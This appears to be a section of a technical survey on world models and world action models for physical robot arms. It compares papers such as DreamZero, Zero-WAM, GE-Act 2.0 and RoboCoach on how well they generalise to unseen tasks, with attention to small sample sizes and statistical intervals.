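Nearly all the world-model agents described so far worked in simulators. On a physical robot, someone usually has to put the objects back after each attempt and judge whether it succeeded. Only a few teams have used real robot arms to test world-model agents trained by reinforcement learning. The larger physical trials use WAMs, which learn by imitating demonstrations instead.

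### World models trained by reinforcement learning

In *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World* (2023), Feng, Hansen and colleagues pretrained a world model on recordings from a physical xArm. The arm then used the model to plan its actions, and they trained the model further on each new attempt. To keep the planner from exploiting the model's errors, they made it weigh a plan's predicted return against the model's uncertainty. If the planner subtracts uncertainty from return, a plan with a return of 10 and an uncertainty of 4 scores 6, while a plan with a return of 8 and an uncertainty of 1 scores 7 and is chosen.

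Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised success on a real robot arm from 22% to 67%. The agent also learned four of five unseen tasks within about 20 attempts and failed on the other. Each result is an average over 18 trials and two training runs. They describe the unseen tasks as variations, so the results on them are better evidence about new versions of a task than about new kinds of reward.

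*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) comes closer to isolating the world model's contribution. It describes MPAIL2, an agent that infers its reward from demonstrations that don't include the demonstrator's actions. In one condition, only the encoder and dynamics carried over to a new but related task. MPAIL2 consistently learned such tasks faster than an agent starting from scratch. When the agent acted through its learned policy instead of planning, pretraining made it worse. The proposed explanation is that the planner can reject actions proposed by the old policy when they conflict with the new reward and value estimates. This is the most direct evidence from physical robots that an outdated policy can hold back an agent whose world model is still useful.

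*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) trained a world model on four hours of undirected play with a T-shaped block. A policy then learned to push the block to the centre of a board at a set angle, training entirely inside world models and without demonstrations. It was then run on a physical arm. The goal was new in the sense that the play had none, but four hours of pushing one block probably covered most of the movements the task needed.

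Other successors changed the objects or surroundings more than the goal. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) trained a planning agent in simulation to align a wrench with a nut of one size, then tested it on a physical robot with nuts of two other sizes. The agent succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts with one of the new sizes and 5 of 15 with the other. *AdaPower* (2025) adapted a video world model with 200 clips from a physical Franka arm and used it to guide a pretrained VLA. It reports that average success improved by more than 30% over five tasks with 20 attempts each.

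*World Action Planner* (2026) combines a general vision-language model with a world model fine-tuned on ten failed attempts by the physical robot and no successful ones. The world model could still generate plausible video of the robot placing the green can used in those attempts, and also a purple can that was not in its training data. This fits the earlier evidence that failures are useful training data, although placing a can of another colour is only a small change of goal.

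### How DreamZero predicts video and actions together

Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, tested much less familiar tasks. Their WAM, DreamZero, has 14 billion parameters and starts from Wan2.1, a video generator trained on web video. Given past images $o$, an instruction $c$ and the robot's joint positions $q$, it predicts the next stretch of video $v$ and the matching actions $a$:

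$$p(v,a\mid o,c,q)=p(v\mid o,c,q)\;p(a\mid o,v,q)$$

The first factor describes what carrying out the instruction should look like. The second is an inverse dynamics model, which works out the movements that would produce that video. DreamZero learns both in one network and runs in a loop:

1. It starts with random noise for the next 1.6 seconds of video and actions, and gradually refines both together.
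2. The robot carries out the actions while the network prepares the next batch.
3. Real camera images replace the predicted ones in the network's memory, so that errors in the video don't build up from one batch to the next.

DreamZero generates a single future that should satisfy the instruction, without comparing alternatives as a planner would. Skipping the search saves computation, but the network is so large that each batch originally took 5.7 seconds. Ye and colleagues cut this to 0.15 seconds.

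### Why varied data may matter more than repetition

Robot datasets often contain hundreds of demonstrations of the same task. For DreamZero, Ye and colleagues recorded about 500 hours of operators remotely controlling the two-armed AgiBot G1 in 22 places, including homes, shops and restaurants. Operators dropped a task once it had appeared in 50 recordings and had to suggest new tasks.

In a smaller experiment, they compared training on 500 hours of varied data with training on 500 hours of repeated demonstrations covering 70 tasks. The model trained on varied data averaged 50% task progress (standard error 6.3 points), and the model trained on repeated demonstrations averaged 33% (standard error 4.2 points). Their explanation is that Wan2.1 already provides much of the ability to predict video, so robot training mainly has to teach which movements produce which changes in the image. Repeated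 demonstrations teach this for only a few arm positions and arrangements of objects.

The difference is probably not due to chance, but the test used easy pick-and-place tasks that resembled the training data. The result therefore shows that variety helps with new objects and places, but only suggests that it would help with new tasks.

### DreamZero on unseen verbs and motions

Ye and colleagues then tested ten tasks that were missing from DreamZero's robot data:

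- untying shoelaces and similar knots
- taking a hat off a mannequin
- drawing a circle
- pulling a straw out of a cup
- stacking cubes
- painting with a brush
- ironing
- shaking hands
- folding a map
- pulling a cart

Each model made eight attempts per task, across four robots. A second test used a one-armed Franka robot and models trained on DROID, a public dataset. This test included 20 tasks whose verbs don't occur in DROID, with two attempts at each. The table compares DreamZero with VLAs pretrained on thousands of hours of robot data.

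| Test | Attempts per model | DreamZero | Pretrained VLAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, familiar tasks: average progress | 80 | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, unseen tasks: average progress | 80 | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka, unseen tasks: average progress | 40 | 49% | 31% and 33% |
| Franka, unseen tasks: full success | 40 | 22.5% | 12.5% and 7.5% |

DreamZero made more than twice as much progress as the VLAs on the unseen AgiBot tasks. However, the progress measure gives partial credit. In the Franka test, DreamZero completed only 9 of 40 attempts, compared with 5 and 3 for the two VLAs, and differences this small could be due to chance.

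DreamZero also made more than twice as much progress as the VLAs on familiar AgiBot tasks. It kept about 64% of that progress on new tasks, compared with about 59% for the VLAs, so most of its lead on new tasks may come from being a better policy overall. This comparison could slightly understate DreamZero's advantage, because the VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction, much as some policies in CRAFT's tests repeated old tasks. Those attempts could earn partial credit without any understanding of the new task.

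Some of the tasks had new goals, such as shaking hands, but others were close to tasks in the training data. Ye and colleagues define a task by its motion and type of object, so folding socks counts as new to a robot that has folded shirts. DreamZero had been trained on stacking bowls before it was tested on stacking cubes, and ironing resembles wiping a table. Its highest score on an unseen task was 85.7%, for taking off a hat, which mostly involves grasping and lifting. The instructions described movements as well as goals. For the shoelaces, the robot was instructed to grasp both loops and move its arms apart, which was the movement the task required.

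Most failures came from the predicted video rather than from turning it into actions. When instructed to draw a line on a whiteboard, DreamZero generated a video of the robot passing the marker from one hand to the other, and the robot did that. In another example, the robot picked up bread before opening the oven, then got stuck at the oven door with the bread in its gripper. These failures look more like cases of unknown reward than of wrong prediction, because the movements were physically possible but didn't accomplish the task.

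Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero further on 12 minutes of video, without recorded actions, of people doing nine tasks absent from its earlier training. Its average progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. With 20 minutes of video from another robot, it reached 55.4%. These increases are promising but uncertain, because each average has a standard error of about 8 to 10 percentage points.

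### Zero-WAM: a human video as the instruction

*Zero-WAM* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses video to specify the task, but doesn't retrain the model for each task. Its WAM receives a video of a person doing the task, generates a video of the robot doing the same, and then infers the robot's actions from the generated video.

Learning this requires pairs of human and robot videos, which are expensive to film. Zhou and colleagues used image and video generators to turn robot recordings into matching human videos, producing 74,200 pairs that cover about 8,600 tasks. During training, the model can often predict the next second of a familiar task by continuing the robot's recent movement, without using the human video. To prevent this, they added a loss that trains the model to predict several later stretches as well, which are harder to predict without information about the task.

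The physical tests used a two-armed Franka robot and three families of tasks, with 30 attempts at each. LingBot-VA, another WAM, received detailed written instructions instead of a video.

| Task family | Robot demonstrations | What was new in the test | LingBot-VA | Zero-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object in a container | 120 | Object or container | 13/30 | 16/30 |
| Move three objects in a given order | 96 | Order, objects and containers | 3/30 | 10/30 |
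| Insert two table legs | 36 | Choice of holes | 0/30 | 5/30 |

The robot had trained on all three families, so the aims were not new. The results show that it can work out from a video which object, order or hole to use. The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, and the differences in the other two rows are borderline. Across all 90 attempts, Zero-WAM's lead of 31 successes to 16 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two models also differ in pretraining, so the video instructions may not explain all of it.

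Zhou and colleagues tested entirely new tasks only in simulation. On seven held-out RoboTwin 2.0 tasks, Zero-WAM had an average success rate of 47.0%, compared with 17.5% for LingBot-VA. Some of these tasks had new aims, such as opening a microwave, where Zero-WAM succeeded 59% of the time. It succeeded only 9% of the time at stacking three blocks. Like a robot demonstration, a human video provides more information than a reward function.

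### GE-Act 2.0: success follows practice

The AgiBot Research Team ran a much larger physical test in *GE-Act 2.0* (2026). Their WAM first predicts a future scene and then infers the actions that lead to it. They tested it on 100 tasks from 20 groups of skills, including picking, pouring, folding and inserting. Each version attempted every task ten times on each of two types of robot, so its average on each type covers 1,000 attempts.

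| Hours of data in the final training stage | G1-OP robot | G2-90D robot |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 17.1% | 13.4% |
| 1,200 | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| 5,000 | 27.3% | 23.5% |
| 30,000 | 44.1% | 31.1% |

The test held out scenes, backgrounds, lighting and individual objects, but not skills, so it measured whether a robot that had learned to pour could do so with a different cup in a different room. Earlier work had the same aim. The smaller versions used more data than the hours in the table suggest, because all four versions started from components pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of data.

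Success at a skill depended strongly on how much training data covered it. The AgiBot team compared each skill's hours of training data with the success rate of the largest G1-OP model, leaving out the easy skill of closing things, and found a correlation of 0.80. In their fitted curve, ten times as much data multiplies the odds of success by about seven, which would raise a 10% success rate to about 44%.

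Opening and closing zips had 16.4 hours of training data, and the robots failed in all 240 attempts. Passing an object between arms had 591 hours, and G1-OP succeeded 70% of the time. The amount of training data may not explain the whole difference, since zips are difficult to grip and people may collect more data for skills that robots can already manage. Straightening objects had 511 hours, but the success rate was only 30%.

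Some knowledge transferred between robots. G2-90D supplied less than 2% of the final-stage data, yet its average success more than doubled. It succeeded at flipping objects 20% of the time with only 1.2 hours of its own practice at the task. Practice with one robot can evidently help another use the same skill, which is different from learning a skill that neither has practised.

### RoboCoach and what 20 trials can tell

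*RoboCoach* tests whether a physical robot can combine known skills along new routes. Its world model helps to choose the training data and does not plan the robot's movements. WMPO and DexWAC train a policy on imagined experience, whereas RoboCoach uses imagined attempts to find the skills that most need real demonstrations:

1. Separate policies for skills such as picking, placing and pressing carry out a task inside the world model.
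2. A trained judge estimates how much of each step is complete, and the system records the first step that runs out of time.
3. People demonstrate the two steps that most often cause failure.
4. Only the policies for those skills train on the new demonstrations.

Three rounds added 150 demonstrations for each of two physical robots. The average success rate on the training routes rose from 13.3% to 75.0% on a Franka arm and from 40.0% to 83.8% on a two-armed AgileX robot. RoboCoach's developers then tested four routes they had kept out of training. The last column shows the range of underlying success rates compatible with each result.

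| New route | Success on the related training routes | Success on the new route | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the table, then make tea | 20/20 and 18/20 | 13/20 | 43–82% |
| Press the green button, then pull the lamp cord | 14/20 and 17/20 | 3/20 | 5–36% |
| Place the shoes in reverse order, then close the box | 12/20 | 5/20 | 11–47% |
| Press the two buttons in reverse order | 14/20 | 7/20 | 18–57% |

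The intervals come from Wilson's formula. For an observed success rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, with $z=1.96$, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With 13 successes in 20 trials, the robot's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 50% to above 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between policies with true success rates of 35% and 50%, researchers would need about 170 trials of each.

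The comparison policy, a single VLA that received the same number of demonstrations spread evenly over the tasks, failed in all 80 attempts. Zero successes in 20 trials is compatible with a success rate of up to 16%, so RoboCoach's three successes on the button-and-cord route aren't convincing evidence of an advantage on that route. But its total of 28 out of 80 is far too high to be chance. The comparison policy was also weak on the training routes, with only 4 successes out of 20 at both making tea and pressing the two buttons, so its 80 failures don't show that it had particular trouble with new combinations.

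Comparisons within RoboCoach are more informative. Reversing the order of the shoes or buttons reduced successes from 26 out of 40 to 12 out of 40, even though the robot used the same skills. If the steps' success rates simply multiplied, the button-and-cord route should have worked at least 60% of the time, but it worked only 15% of the time. The start-state gap seen in RoboCombine could explain this. The overall goals were new combinations of familiar steps.

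### What physical trials add and what they lack

A physical test includes effects that a simulator may get wrong or leave out. In the GE-Act 2.0 trials, G1-OP often dropped large cups when shaking them, while G2-90D's wider gripper held them more securely. G2-90D did better on that group of skills despite having far less training data. A difference between two robots' scores can therefore come from their hardware. No measure of the model's predictions would have revealed the gripper's effect.

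The intervals understate the problem of small samples because they account only for chance variation between attempts. A different training run or choice of tasks could also change the result. Each of GE-Act 2.0's averages is based on 1,000 attempts, which is a great improvement, but each individual task still had only ten.

It is also hard to know which tasks were in a pretrained model's training data. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining data for the VLAs in their test may have included some of the "unseen" tasks. DreamZero's video generator was trained on web video, which very likely includes people untying shoelaces. "Unseen" therefore means absent from DreamZero's robot training data, and the model could have learned what the task looks like from videos of people.

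The developers ran these evaluations themselves, usually choosing the tasks, the comparison systems and the scoring rules. It helps to fix the rules, as the AgiBot team did by setting a success criterion for every task in advance and using one version of the model for the whole suite. Ye and colleagues released DreamZero's weights and the code to run it on RoboArena, a public benchmark for physical robots, so others can test it.

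The WAMs' main limitation for testing new rewards is that they have no separate reward function. An experimenter can't keep DreamZero's dynamics, replace its objective and see whether the robot's behaviour changes to match. A new instruction changes the predicted video and the actions together, so a failure could come from misinterpreting the instruction or from not finding actions that achieve it. Feng and colleagues' agent and MPAIL2 keep dynamics and objective separate, but their tests involved only a few related tasks.

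### Whether video pretraining is closing the gap

One view is that robots will handle new tasks once their models have learned from enough video. The best support for this is DreamZero, which partly succeeded at tasks missing from its robot data. A larger video model also did better in Ye and colleagues' tests. On easy pick-and-place tasks, the 14-billion-parameter version averaged 50% progress and a 5-billion-parameter version averaged 21%. VLAs of matching sizes, trained on the same varied data, made no progress. GE-Act 2.0's success was still rising at 30,000 hours.

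Two other WAMs show how quickly the amount of data is growing. *SWAM* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used about 47,000 hours of general video, human activity and robot demonstrations. Its model succeeded 40.0% of the time on three physical tasks with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, compared with 23.3% for the best alternative. *Riemann-1.0* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2026) used more than 200,000 hours and reports 85.0% success on long physical tasks. The paper does not present these tasks as held out, so the result shows how reliable such a robot can become but gives little evidence of how well it handles new aims.

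The opposing view is that these systems mostly recombine familiar motions. GE-Act 2.0's results fit this view well, since it was more successful at skills it had practiced for longer and never succeeded at the zip tasks. DreamZero's errors also fit, since it tended to generate a familiar action, such as passing the marker, when it should have drawn a line. RoboCoach's robots struggled even when only the order of familiar steps changed.

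The two views overlap, because recombining motions can produce a task the robot has never done. Untying a shoelace may require only grasping and pulling, if the robot knows where to grasp and which way to pull. It could learn that from video even if it can't learn a new grip that way. The evidence for recombination is currently stronger, because DreamZero's clearest successes involve movements close to its training data and the largest physical test didn't hold out any skills.

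None of these physical trials isolates the effect of video pretraining, because DreamZero and the VLAs also differ in what they learn to predict and in their architecture. Simulated tests by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues suggest that pretraining on general video isn't enough by itself. A model that started from a video generator and trained only on RoboTwin's training tasks averaged 11% on the unseen ones. The same kind of model reached 36% when it also received human videos as instructions, without any additional robot pretraining. *SWAM* also raises the concern that learning to predict actions may weaken the links between language and video that made the generator useful.

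A better test would train the same network on the same robot data, with and without video pretraining, and measure success on motions that are common in human video but rare in the robot data. Using a zip would be a good motion to test first.
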